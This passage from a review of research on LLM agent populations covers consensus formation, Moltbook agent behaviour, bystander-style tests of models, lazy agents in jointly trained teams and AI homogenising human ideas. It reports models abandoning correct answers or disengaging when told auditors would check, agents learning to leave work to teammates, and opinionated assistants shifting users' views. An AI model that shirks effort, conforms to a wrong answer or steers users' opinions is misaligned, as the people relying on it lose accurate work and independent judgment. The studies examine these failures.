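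A network divided in this way can still have a high rate of matches. Each network has 24 links. If its two halves use different letters and only two links connect them, 22 of the 24 possible pairings (92 per cent) still match. The failures all involve agents at the border, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that agents who connected different parts of a network matched less often than others in it.

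Restricting contact can also help a group agree. Flint and colleagues had found that large groups of Llama agents never settled on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more", when any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) reports that groups could agree on "old" or "young" in two types of network where agents had roughly equal numbers of contacts. Agreement disappeared again when the researchers kept the number of contacts but no longer let agents keep the same neighbours. Lasting neighbourhoods evidently let a word become established locally. Even in the best case, groups agreed on "less" or "more" in only 10 per cent of runs.

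### When agents see only part of the group

Networks also change how strongly an agent responds to what it sees. Baumann and Starnini told agents running on the small model Mistral 7B how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, then had them decide whether to share it too. If 2 out of 10 had shared it, the agent did so at most 1 per cent of the time. If 20 out of 100 had, it did so between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. Both cases amount to 20 per cent of contacts, and the formula of De Marzo and colleagues depends only on that percentage.

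This makes it risky to measure agents in one large group and apply the result elsewhere. Baumann and Starnini took the response of an agent with 155 contacts and assumed that every agent would respond in the same way to the same percentage. They predicted that posts would take over every network from even the smallest starting group, which did not happen in the simulations. Predictions based on the response at each agent's actual number of contacts were close to the simulated outcomes.

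A β estimated from prompts that list 49 other agents may therefore be wrong for an agent that follows five. The size of the error for opinions is unknown, because agents in this experiment could not take back a share and were told to maximise engagement. The study also used only one model and four posts.

### Agents with personalities, allies and arguments

*Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) added several features of real discussion. Its groups usually had 32 agents, each with its own persona or area of expertise. Each agent's prompt described some of its contacts as friendly and others as unfriendly. Over eight rounds, the agents exchanged short messages stating a position and one reason for it. Two thirds of the questions were competition mathematics problems with two possible answers, and the rest were political statements to agree or disagree with.

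El and colleagues ran 9,600 such groups on four small models. They predicted each agent's next opinion with

P(+1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Σ wⱼsⱼ + g)))

Here sⱼ is contact j's opinion, either +1 or −1, wⱼ is that contact's influence, and g is the agent's own leaning. This is the same S-shaped curve as before, because ½[tanh(x) + 1] equals 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)), but each agent now has its own leaning, and friendly contacts can count for more than unfriendly ones.

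Most groups began with weak opinions, meaning that an agent asked the same question five times often gave mixed answers. Opinions became firmer as the agents talked, and groups increasingly reached consensus. The fitted influence weights help explain why. Friendly contacts always had a strong pull, with weights between 0.99 and 3.03. Unfriendly contacts had weights between −0.47 and 0.73, and the weight was clearly positive in six of the eight combinations of model and question type. Agents therefore usually moved towards the opinions even of contacts described to them as unfriendly, which makes it hard for two opposing camps to last.

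The initial majority did not always win. In 11 to 12 per cent of groups running on GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.5 9B, it weakened to a near-even split or lost its lead. On the mathematics problems, groups running on any of the four models switched from the wrong answer to the correct one more often than the reverse. Contacts with the correct answer also had more influence than contacts with the wrong one. They may have given better reasons, but the formula ignores the content of messages, so it can't show whether they did. On political statements, which had no correct answer, groups in three of the four models drifted towards the political right.

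The formula predicted an agent's next opinion with a balanced accuracy of 75 to 86 per cent, where assuming no change would score 50. Accuracy was lower, at 61 to 77 per cent, when it predicted all eight rounds from the starting opinions. Part of the uncertainty is unavoidable, since groups with identical agents, contacts and questions often ended differently. The formula is better at estimating how many groups will reach consensus than at identifying which ones will.

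### Which limits the later studies remove

De Marzo and colleagues assume that identical agents without memory choose between two options, and that every agent sees all the others. Later studies together relax all of these assumptions, but no single study does.

| Study | Options | Agents | Meetings remembered | What an agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues | 2 | Identical | None | Everyone's opinion |
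| Flint and colleagues | 2 | Identical | 5 | One random partner at a time |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | 10 | Identical | 2, 5 or 10 | One of three neighbours at a time |
| Baumann and Starnini | 2 | Identical | None | How many contacts have shared |
| El and colleagues | 2 | Different personas | None | Messages from contacts |

Only El and colleagues tested a mixed-model group. Half of its 64 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The formula predicted their next opinions about as well as it had for the smaller models, but this does not show that mixing models preserves disagreement.

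The tanh model suggests that mixing agents with opposing biases may not keep a group divided. Suppose half the agents have a bias of 0.4 towards A and the other half an equal bias towards B, all with β = 2. Either half alone would always end up on its favoured side. When the halves are mixed, any small lead grows until the group settles at a balance of about 0.85 towards one opinion. About 86 per cent of the agents biased against that opinion then hold it anyway. An even split becomes stable only if the opposing biases exceed about 0.44. Nobody has tested this prediction with language models. Equal and opposite biases may also be uncommon, since most of the nine models that De Marzo and colleagues compared leaned in broadly similar directions across the opinion pairs.

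## Agents that do not respond, object or contribute

The formulas for how a group settles on one opinion assume that agents react to what they read, but some agents hardly do. They may fail to reply, change their opinions, object or do their share of the work, and each of these failures needs its own measure. Most of the evidence on the first three comes from Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, while the evidence on shared work comes from controlled tests.

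### How Moltbook works

Moltbook, a site resembling Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment, vote and create topic communities called submolts, while people can only watch. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports over 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, but *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) found posts from only about 121,000 accounts between 27 January and 9 March.

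Agents typically connect to Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer. The program downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server every 30 minutes (every few hours before 5 February), and the agent works through it by reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for reading replies to the agent's own posts.

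### Not replying

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) studied the platform's first three and a half days. A comment on a post has depth 1, a reply to that comment has depth 2, and so on. The average depth was 1.07 and the maximum was 5, whereas discussions on Reddit often reach 10 or more. Half of all first comments arrived within 24 seconds, but 93.5 per cent of comments never got a reply.

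Holtz also measured reciprocity, the share of links from one agent to another that the second agent returned. In some human networks it is between 30 and 70 per cent. The table compares his results with those of Zerhoudi and colleagues and of *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 148,335 agents.

| Study | Data up to | Posts with a comment | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 94.6% | 19.7% |
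| Feng and colleagues | 28 February | 34.4% | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 40.4% | 3.3% |

In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 85.6 per cent of threads contained no replies to comments, and in 91.4 per cent the original poster never commented.

Spam explains much of the drop in comments, which could otherwise be read as growing indifference. Feng and colleagues found that 57.2 per cent of posts were automated commands for creating a digital token, and 356,389 of these appeared on 9 February alone. If none of the token posts received a comment, only about 20 per cent of the other posts went without one. That is close to the 19 per cent in Li and colleagues' data, which end on 8 February and leave out the most repeated posts.

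Mass commenting also lowers reciprocity. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of the 1.8 million comments that Li and colleagues collected. An account that comments on 5,000 agents and gets no answer adds 5,000 one-way links, even if the other agents talk to each other normally.

The figures on threads have two further problems. Moltbook's interface did not return all the deeper replies, and Zerhoudi and colleagues collected full threads for only 7,243 busy posts, so they may have overstated how flat the threads were. Also, 92.7 per cent of the agents with at least five recorded actions had been inactive for more than two days when the data ended, so some agents that wrote posts may not have returned because their owners had switched them off.

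### Not updating

Li and colleagues tested whether votes changed what agents wrote:

1. They took ten consecutive posts by one agent and picked the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest.
2. Using embeddings, they measured whether the agent's next ten posts moved towards the popular posts and away from the unpopular ones.
3. They repeated the calculation after shuffling the scores among the ten posts.

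Their measure, net progress, is the increase in distance from the unpopular posts minus the increase in distance from the popular ones. If the distance from the unpopular posts rises from 0.20 to 0.24 and the distance from the popular ones falls from 0.20 to 0.15, net progress is 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. The actual values centred on zero and looked almost the same as those from shuffled scores.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the votes gave the agents little to learn from. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9 per cent of posts had no upvotes. When several of an agent's ten posts tie at zero, the choice of best and worst is partly arbitrary, and even a responsive agent would show little progress.

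Li and colleagues ran a second test that did not depend on votes, comparing the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts moved no closer to that post than to a random post from the same day. This rules out a strong general tendency to take up other agents' topics. But the test would miss an agent that changed its mind within the thread, and an agent that answers a question about tax software has no reason to write its next 20 posts about tax.

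Feng and colleagues report that agents do respond to rewards. For each agent, they calculated the share of posts made after its most upvoted one. The average was about 60 per cent among agents with the most karma, Moltbook's score for accumulated approval, and fell to about 35 per cent near the middle of the ranking. Chance could produce much of this pattern. If the most upvoted post is equally likely to be any of an agent's *n* posts, the expected share is (n − 1)/2n, which is 33 per cent for three posts, 45 per cent for ten and almost 50 per cent for a hundred. Only values above 50 per cent need another explanation, and one possibility is that upvotes were easier to get in the platform's first weeks.

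Agents also strayed from the personas described in their profiles. Feng and colleagues set a similarity threshold that 5 per cent of randomly paired posts and profiles would exceed. When matched with their own agent's profile, only 5.8 per cent of posts and 11.0 per cent of comments exceeded it. After an agent's most upvoted post, the average similarity between its posts and its profile fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The researchers attribute this fall to the reward of upvotes, but similarity also declined generally over agents' first week, and they did not compare these agents with others that had received no such reward.

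Agents can drift from their personas without adapting to the group. Li and colleagues found that agents drifted in unrelated directions and were as likely to move away from the average content as towards it.

### Not objecting

To see whether agents argued, Zerhoudi and colleagues used a classifier trained on human debates and social media. It classed 34.2 per cent of messages as supporting the one they answered, 1.3 per cent as rephrasing it and 0.01 per cent as conflicting with it. The remaining 64.6 per cent were classed as having no argumentative relation to it, a category that could include questions and thanks as well as irrelevant advertisements.

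The figure for conflict is probably too low. Feng and colleagues used a language model to detect hostility towards another agent and found it in 3.6 per cent of comments even where the original post was not hostile. Hostility is not the same as disagreement, but a rate several hundred times higher suggests that the conflict classifier missed many objections.

Most hostile comments received no reply, and most of the replies were neutral. Feng and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal from conflict. But almost all comments on Moltbook go unanswered, so the silence may have nothing to do with hostility. To show avoidance, they would need to compare reply rates for hostile and ordinary comments. Agents also did not always stay out of conflict, since the share of hostile comments rose to 13.7 per cent under hostile posts.

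The token spam provides clearer evidence that agents can object. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the spam, 305 of them complaints. Some complaints came from communities that the spam had not reached. Still, complaints were rare compared with the about 600,000 token posts.

Agents hardly ever used votes to object. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The researchers also cite the very weak correlation between upvotes and post length (0.06) as evidence that votes do not reflect quality. That evidence is weaker, since longer posts are not necessarily better.

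### Behaviour from instructions and behaviour from the model

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to find six changes to the files, and compared activity before and after each change. The table shows four of the six changes.

| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| 8 February: limits on new agents | Actions on an agent's first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February: ban on crypto promotion in the main community | Crypto posts there fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
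| 25 February: puzzle before posting, looser rules on following | Posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March: new checklist | Posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

General advice, such as to upvote helpful posts, had little visible effect when it was not part of the checklist. The researchers attribute posting volume, spam and voting to the instructions, because these changed when the instructions did. They attribute to the models the behaviours that persisted through all six changes: similar self-descriptions, a flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and agents not returning to threads they had started.

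The second inference does not follow for absent authors. The checklist did not tell agents to respond to activity on their posts until around 1 March, and the data cover only four days after that change. An agent that had not been told to look for replies would not return to its posts, whatever model it ran on. Researchers could separate the effects of the model and the checklist by running the same models with the old and new checklists, and different models with the same checklist.

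Some effects of instructions are also uncertain. After 8 February, new agents averaged 3.6 posts and therefore only about 0.4 comments on their first day, far below the new limit of 20. The limit could explain the low comment average if about 2 per cent of new agents had previously written nearly all the comments. But the flood of token posts began the next day, and accounts created to post tokens would also have lowered the average. The crypto ban cut the number of crypto posts in the main community by 83 per cent, but their share of posts fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 per cent because total posting fell too.

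### People and scripts behind the accounts

A person must verify each Moltbook agent by email and with a post on X. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 linked X accounts, nearly all with a single agent, and concluded that nobody was running agents in bulk. The account counts are weak evidence for this, because someone who wanted many agents could have opened many X accounts, and 71 per cent of the linked accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description.

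Owners can also tell their agents what to post. Feng and colleagues cite an analysis by Ning Li that traced many of Moltbook's viral events to people. Other accounts may not use a language model for each message. The busiest long-running account acted 58,995 times, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions, which is too fast for a model to have read and answered each post. The failure rates for "agents" therefore include scripts that don't read posts.

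The data end no later than 9 March 2026, so these studies describe Moltbook's first six weeks. They show that a large agent network can be busy even when its agents interact little, but they don't show how much of this pattern comes from the models themselves.

### Loafing and bystanders among people

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task because they share it. In 1979 Latané, Williams and Harkins asked people to shout as loudly as they could. Participants wore blindfolds and headphones, and were about a quarter quieter when they believed five others were shouting with them than when they shouted alone. The others were not shouting, so poor coordination could not explain the difference.

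The bystander effect is a similar reluctance to help when others could. In a 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané, participants heard over an intercom what seemed to be another person having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only witness, 85 per cent sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear it.

Less effort from each person doesn't always harm the group. If five people each have a 31 per cent chance of acting and decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84 per cent, about the same as for a lone witness. But if the five are copies of one agent that always make the same decision, the chance stays at 31 per cent, so homogenisation makes diffused responsibility more dangerous.

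### Testing for a bystander effect in models

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave three models a puzzle in which they had to follow three linked facts through a set of log entries to find an identifier. The prompt also always contained a wrong identifier. They placed the puzzle in 300 contexts taken from three existing benchmarks.

The prompt mentioned zero, one, two, three or five "auditors", named after real models, that would check the answer and correct errors, but no auditor took part. Prompts that mentioned two or more also included the claim that the auditors had all agreed on the wrong identifier. Shehata and Li define the loafing rate as the share of trials in which the model adopted this identifier as its final answer. A model from another company judged whether it had done so, without being shown which auditors the prompt had mentioned.

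The table shows four of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The first four columns of figures give accuracy.

| Model and context | No auditor | One | Two | Five | Loafing rate with two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, software issues | 100% | 97% | 23% | 37% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4, conversations | 98% | 25% | 9% | 8% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, assistant tasks | 97% | 95% | 59% | 76% | 28% |
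| Claude Sonnet 4.6, software issues | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Only the condition with one auditor tests the effect of another agent's presence without a declared wrong answer. It changed accuracy by at most four percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. Accuracy mostly collapsed when the prompt added a unanimous wrong answer, so the experiment mainly tests conformity.

The experiments on people also used imaginary groups, so that isn't a problem in itself. But Latané and colleagues measured effort directly, as loudness, whereas Shehata and Li infer it from the answer, and a model can work hard and still go along with a wrong answer. On software issues with two auditors, GPT-5.4 scored 3.40 out of 5 for citing the relevant facts but was right only 23 per cent of the time, so in some trials it evidently found the evidence and then gave the wrong answer. A short explanation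 doesn't prove low effort either, since on assistant tasks the model scored only 1.07 even when it worked alone and was always right.

The exception, and the closest case to loafing, is GPT-5.4 in the context of conversations. A single auditor reduced its accuracy there from 98 to 25 per cent, although it adopted the wrong answer in only 7 per cent of trials. Shehata and Li call this kind of failure task disengagement. The context may be partly responsible, because Claude also ignored the wrong identifier and failed the puzzle in about half of the conversation trials, with or without auditors.

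They also propose a law of decay:

expected accuracy = S₀ · exp(−(H/γ) · L)

S₀ is the model's accuracy when it works alone, H is the difficulty of the task, and γ is the model's resistance. L is the total pressure, and every auditor adds to it. The form of the formula is an assumption, and its parameters have not been estimated. Accuracy often rose again as the number of auditors went from two to five, which the paper attributes to differences in who the auditors were. Social loafing would predict that accuracy falls as auditors are added.

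A more direct test would leave out the wrong answer and measure how much work an agent does. Researchers could ask an agent to look for faults in 40 files, tell it that zero, two or five other agents have the same task, and count the files it opens. Opening fewer files would be sensible if the other agents covered the rest, so the researchers would also have to run the whole group and count the faults the group misses.

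### Lazy agents in jointly trained teams

An agent can also learn to leave work to others. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the lazy agent problem. It can arise when developers train several agents together and give them all the same reward for the team's result.

Suppose agent A succeeds 80 per cent of the time while agent B does nothing. When B starts to help, its clumsy attempts lower the team's success rate to 70 per cent, although a skilled B would raise it to 95. Training that favours immediate improvements will teach B to stay idle. Each agent also learns little about its own actions from a shared reward, because in a team of ten, most of the variation in reward comes from what the other nine do.

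A common proposal is to reward each agent for the difference it makes:

agent's reward = team's result − result without that agent

This removes much of the noise but does not change which action is best for the agent, because the second term is the same whatever the agent does. In the example, an idle B would earn 0 points, a clumsy B −10 and a skilled B +15. B would still have to get through the clumsy stage, so developers might need to train it separately first.

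Difference rewards work poorly when agents are alike. If two agents find the same fault in a program, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero even though the team would have missed the fault without both of them. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have formed. In each order, the first of the two agents to join gets full credit and the other gets none, so each gets half on average. This is fairer, but it also rewards agents for repeating each other's work, so a developer who wants varied contributions may still prefer difference rewards.

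### Goals, memory and named responsibility

Moltbook tried to give agents clearer goals with a new checklist, which made replying to activity on their own posts the top priority and included upvoting anything they enjoyed. Over the next four days, the share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent, while the share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1 to 12.7 per cent. Four days is too short to show that the goal of replying failed. But even if both shares had risen, that would not have been enough, since agents can reply without adapting. A goal such as finding an error in another agent's plan is harder to meet with an empty reply.

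Some kinds of updating require memory, because an agent cannot act on a correction it no longer has. Li and colleagues blame Moltbook's lack of consensus partly on the absence of a shared memory. When they posted 45 questions asking for influential users or notable posts, only 15 received comments and only one received valid recommendations. They list the individual agents as having memory, but Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have none that lasts between sessions. Neither team varied the agents' memory. More memory alone may not help, since agents with longer memories took longer to agree in some of the networks Mehdizadeh and Hilbert studied. A useful test would be to correct an agent in one session and check whether its answer has changed in a later one, with and without a stored record.

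Naming one agent as responsible addresses the bystander problem directly. If an agent acts 85 per cent of the time when a task is its own and 31 per cent when it shares the task with four copies, naming one of the five restores the chance of action to 85 per cent. The task then depends on that agent. A backup that steps in after a deadline would raise the chance to about 98 per cent if its failures were independent of the first agent's, but would add nothing if it always failed in the same cases.

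No study discussed here has tested named responsibility in agents. It may change little on a set puzzle, because telling a model that a single auditor would correct its errors usually had almost no effect. It could matter more in open-ended work, where an agent has to decide whether to act at all.

### Uniform without listening

A group can look uniform even if its members ignore one another. On Moltbook, 62 per cent of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology. AI or technology was also the most common topic in about 80 per cent of the communities that Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed, including one called "philosophy". The likely causes are similar models and identical instructions. Every example post in the instruction files used the community "general", and 63 per cent of posts ended up there. Scripts that copy messages add to the uniformity. Holtz found that 34 per cent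 of early messages were exact duplicates, and that seven texts accounted for 16 per cent of all messages.

Feng and colleagues found recognisable posting patterns in 130 of 189 larger communities and interpret them as shared norms. Agents may have learned these patterns from each other, but a community's description or a single script could also have produced them. If agents learn a norm from each other, newcomers should write differently at first and then move towards it.

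In a controlled setting, researchers can run the same agents under several conditions.

| Condition | If nobody listens | If listening makes the group uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent works alone | As uniform as in the group | More varied than in the group |
| Agents read messages from a group with a different opinion | No change | They move towards that opinion |
| One agent stops following the others | Only that agent changes | The others may change too |

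If agents ignore each other's answers, hiding those answers has no effect, and adding a dissenting agent makes the group's output more varied without changing what the other agents do. Agents may also copy each other in early rounds and then stop reacting, so researchers should repeat the comparison late in the conversation.

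## What happens when people and models influence each other

Models may reduce the variety of ideas among people as well as among agents. Millions of users ask a few models for ideas and arguments, and the models often give similar answers to open-ended requests. Researchers have tested whether users' own work and opinions become more alike as a result, but only over short periods.

### Better works, less variety between them

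In 2024, Doshi and Hauser gave writers story ideas from a model. According to the summary in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), the individual stories improved but resembled each other more. Padmakumar and He also found less variety between essays that people wrote with a model's help. Each story can improve while the set becomes less varied. For example, if ten writers each replace a different mediocre idea with the same good one, all ten stories improve but now share one idea.

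In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) examined which stage of writing causes the loss. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. One group worked without AI. A second group first saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, which they could use or ignore. A third group wrote their own metaphors and then saw five explanations of each from GPT-4o. The table shows the average similarity between a metaphor's embedding and the mean embedding of all the others on the same topic in the same condition.

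| Writers | No AI | AI ideas | Own ideas, AI explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

AI ideas made the metaphors more alike in both groups, and non-native speakers no longer showed significantly more variety than native speakers. The increase in similarity was modest, though. When Dong and Yakura had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each participant, its metaphors reached a similarity of about 0.56.

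AI explanations hardly affected the metaphors, but a large effect was unlikely because participants finished each metaphor before seeing any AI text for it. Taken together, the third group's metaphors and explanations were also more uniform than unaided work. When people supplied the ideas, the ideas therefore stayed varied, but the wording became more uniform.

A separate group of 351 people rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing which writers had used AI. AI ideas raised ratings of aptness and explanation by three to four points. They also raised ratings of novelty and surprise by 4.8 points for native speakers, but the increase for non-native speakers was less than one point and not significant. Writers therefore have a personal reason to accept AI ideas, even though the metaphors become less varied as a group.

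### Editing and rewards for originality

Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, object that people in such experiments often have little reason to stand out and can use AI in only one way. In their two trials, 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. A randomly chosen half of each group could chat freely with GPT-5 mini. Half of the participants could earn a bonus for originality and the rest for technical quality.

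Jo and Raghavan compared the texts using seven embedding models, which gave 28 comparisons across the two trials and two kinds of bonus. AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of the 28 comparisons. The embedding models measure overlapping things, so these 19 results are not independent.

Participants restored much of the variety themselves. The AI's first full drafts were on average 43 per cent more similar to one another than the texts people finally submitted. A bonus for originality made the AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of the seven measures, but had no significant effect on the stories. Even with this bonus, AI-assisted writing was less varied than unaided writing, and its technical quality was somewhat lower. Competition may explain part of the benefit, since the originality bonus went only to the most original quarter of submissions, while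 the quality bonus went to everyone above a set standard.

### Experiments in which variety grew

Exposure to AI does not always make people's ideas more alike. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 people ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants, then asked them for an idea of their own. People who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied set, although their individual ideas were no more creative. The comparison groups may explain why this result differs from Dong and Yakura's. Their unaided writers saw no suggestions, whereas the comparison group here saw other people's ideas, which could also have made answers more alike.

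Using more than one assistant may also help. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports that essays written with two specialised assistants contained more diverse ideas than essays written with one general assistant. The two assistants had different roles and ran on different models, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) describes an experiment that added AI agents to online discussions among students. The experiment had 221 participants in nine threads over four days. Some agents were generic, while others had personas based on Reddit users.

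| Measure | No AI | Generic AI | AI with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between people's posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| People who posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Comments per person | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

People's posts became more varied, although the agents' comments in the researchers' simulations were much more alike than people's. There were only nine threads across three conditions, so one unusual thread could account for much of the difference. Some of the added variety may also have come from people answering the agents' questions. When a student wrote that the family dog had eaten the Thanksgiving meal, an agent asked whether enough was left to save dinner, and the student returned to continue the story. Such details make posts less alike without adding a new point of view.

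The agents also made the discussions more responsive, but people did not post noticeably more often. So the agents may have reduced the apathy people faced from others more than they increased people's own participation.

### When changed opinions become similar opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a later survey. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) reports that AI suggestions similarly led Indian authors to describe their own festivals and food in more generic or exoticised terms.

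Changing people's opinions does not necessarily make them more alike. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), a study of 83 people, 59 per cent changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, compared with 31 per cent for a balanced chatbot and 33 per cent for one that agreed. If 59 per cent of each side in an evenly divided population switched sides, the population would still be evenly divided. Opinions converge when models push people with different views towards the same position, as an assistant with a fixed leaning would.

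*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) measured how opinions spread through a network. The researchers arranged 25 positions in a grid and gave each a starting statement for or against the claim that red meat causes cancer and heart disease. In each of eight rounds, a new participant at every position read the neighbouring statements, chose the one the group would most likely agree with and revised it. The researchers scored each statement as 1, 0 or −1 and calculated the variance of the scores.

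The final variance was 0.45 with people only, 0.20 with half people and half Grok agents, and 0.36 on average with Grok agents only. The mixed network converged most, but Gaubert and colleagues ran the mixed and human networks only once each. Across the 21 Grok-only runs, the final variance had a standard deviation of about 0.3, judging by its confidence interval. That is more than the 0.25 difference between the human and mixed networks. The task also asked participants to estimate the group's view rather than give their own. When Grok agents gave their own opinions instead, their final variance was 0.57.

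### Fewer questions in public

People may also stop contributing to the places where others would have seen their ideas. The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public site for questions about programming. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) cites an estimate by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They compared the site with similar platforms and with regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. The comparison supports the view that ChatGPT caused the decline, provided that activity would otherwise have followed the same trend in all of them. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) reports that the decline was concentrated among newer users with weaker ties to the community.

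*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025. In a sample that an AI system sorted by difficulty, the share of basic questions fell from about 33 per cent before ChatGPT's release to 7 per cent three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in programming could have contributed. Because the figures are shares, the number of advanced questions would still have fallen if the total number of questions fell by more than 72 per cent.

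Common topics lost share to rare ones. The effective number of topics could therefore rise even as fewer people contributed, making a shrinking forum look more diverse.

*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* points out that these people may still be reasoning through their questions, but in private chats. Others cannot read, correct or build on those chats, so their supply of varied material shrinks even if the reasoning continues.

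### Accepting the default

People can also withdraw by accepting a model's answer in place of their own. Castro, Gao and Martin modelled this choice in a working paper described in UCLA Anderson Review's *AI from AI*. In their model, users weigh how well the AI's output matches what they want against the effort of correcting it. Users with common preferences accept the first answer, those with less common preferences refine it, and those with the most unusual preferences do the work themselves.

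Suppose people's preferred tone for a letter ranges from 0 to 100, the AI's default is 50, and correcting it is worth the effort only if it is off by more than 10. Everyone who prefers a tone between 40 and 60 then sends a letter with a tone of 50. Each of them gives up little, but all variation within that group disappears. Under these assumptions, tools that make it easier for people to tell the AI what they want would reduce this loss.

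In trials by Jo and Raghavan, people who wrote pitches with AI took a median of 87 per cent of their three-word sequences from it when a bonus rewarded technical quality, and 67 per cent when the bonus rewarded originality. People with more experience of AI tended to use more of its text, so familiarity does not seem to prevent reliance on defaults. For stories, people who used little AI text produced about as much variety as people without AI, but this comparison does not establish cause because participants chose how much AI text to use.

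### The feedback loop in numbers

A simple illustration, not fitted to data, shows how the effects of repeated exposure could add up. If everyone moves a tenth of the way towards one model's view in each round, the differences between people shrink to 90 per cent of their previous size each time, and the variance of their views shrinks to 0.9², or 81 per cent. After ten rounds, the variance is 0.81¹⁰, or about 12 per cent, of its original value.

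Now suppose people also add fresh, independent variation in each round, from their own experience or from sources other than the model. If F is the variance this adds, then

new variance = 0.81 × old variance + F

The variance settles where the loss equals the gain, at F/0.19, or about 5.3 times F. Variety therefore survives as long as people keep adding it. Halving F would halve the final variance to about 2.6 times the original F, slightly less than the 2.8 times that would remain if the model's pull doubled to a fifth of the way. It therefore matters whether models also reduce the fresh variation. Seeing AI ideas first and losing public forums may both reduce it, while an AI that asks people about their own experience may increase it.

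A population can keep a wide spread of opinions while its average moves towards the model's view, a shift that variance does not measure. In this example, if the fresh variation has no average leaning, only 35 per cent of the original gap between the population's average and the model's view is left after ten rounds.

Older models influence newer ones when developers train the newer ones on text that the older models wrote or influenced. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2023 paper that calls the resulting loss of variety "model collapse". Rare answers are the most likely to disappear. If 1 per cent of texts express an idea, a random sample of 100 texts will miss it about 37 per cent of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the idea has no example of it, and the next model will learn from that model's output. New human writing can bring the idea back, so F matters here too.

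### Personalised AI in simulated research communities

Giving each person different advice might avoid the convergence that a shared model can cause. *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization* (O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea in a simulated community of 100 researchers. Each researcher has 20 yes-or-no choices that represent beliefs, tools and practices. The value of each choice depends on five others, so a researcher who improves one choice at a time can get stuck with a mediocre combination.

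In each round, a researcher copies a more successful neighbour, tries changing one choice, or asks an AI about the last four choices on the list. The standard AI passes on a top-performing researcher's four choices. The personalised AI tries all 16 combinations of the four and recommends the one that best fits the other choices of the researcher who asked. In one version of the simulation, asking the AI replaces copying a neighbour, and in the other it replaces trying a change alone. The table shows which community did best in the long run.

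| AI takes the place of | Chance of asking it instead | Best community |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | 25% | Everyone has personalised AI |
| Copying | 75% | Half have personalised AI |
| Exploring | 25% | Everyone has personalised AI, by a small margin |
| Exploring | 75% | Half have personalised AI |

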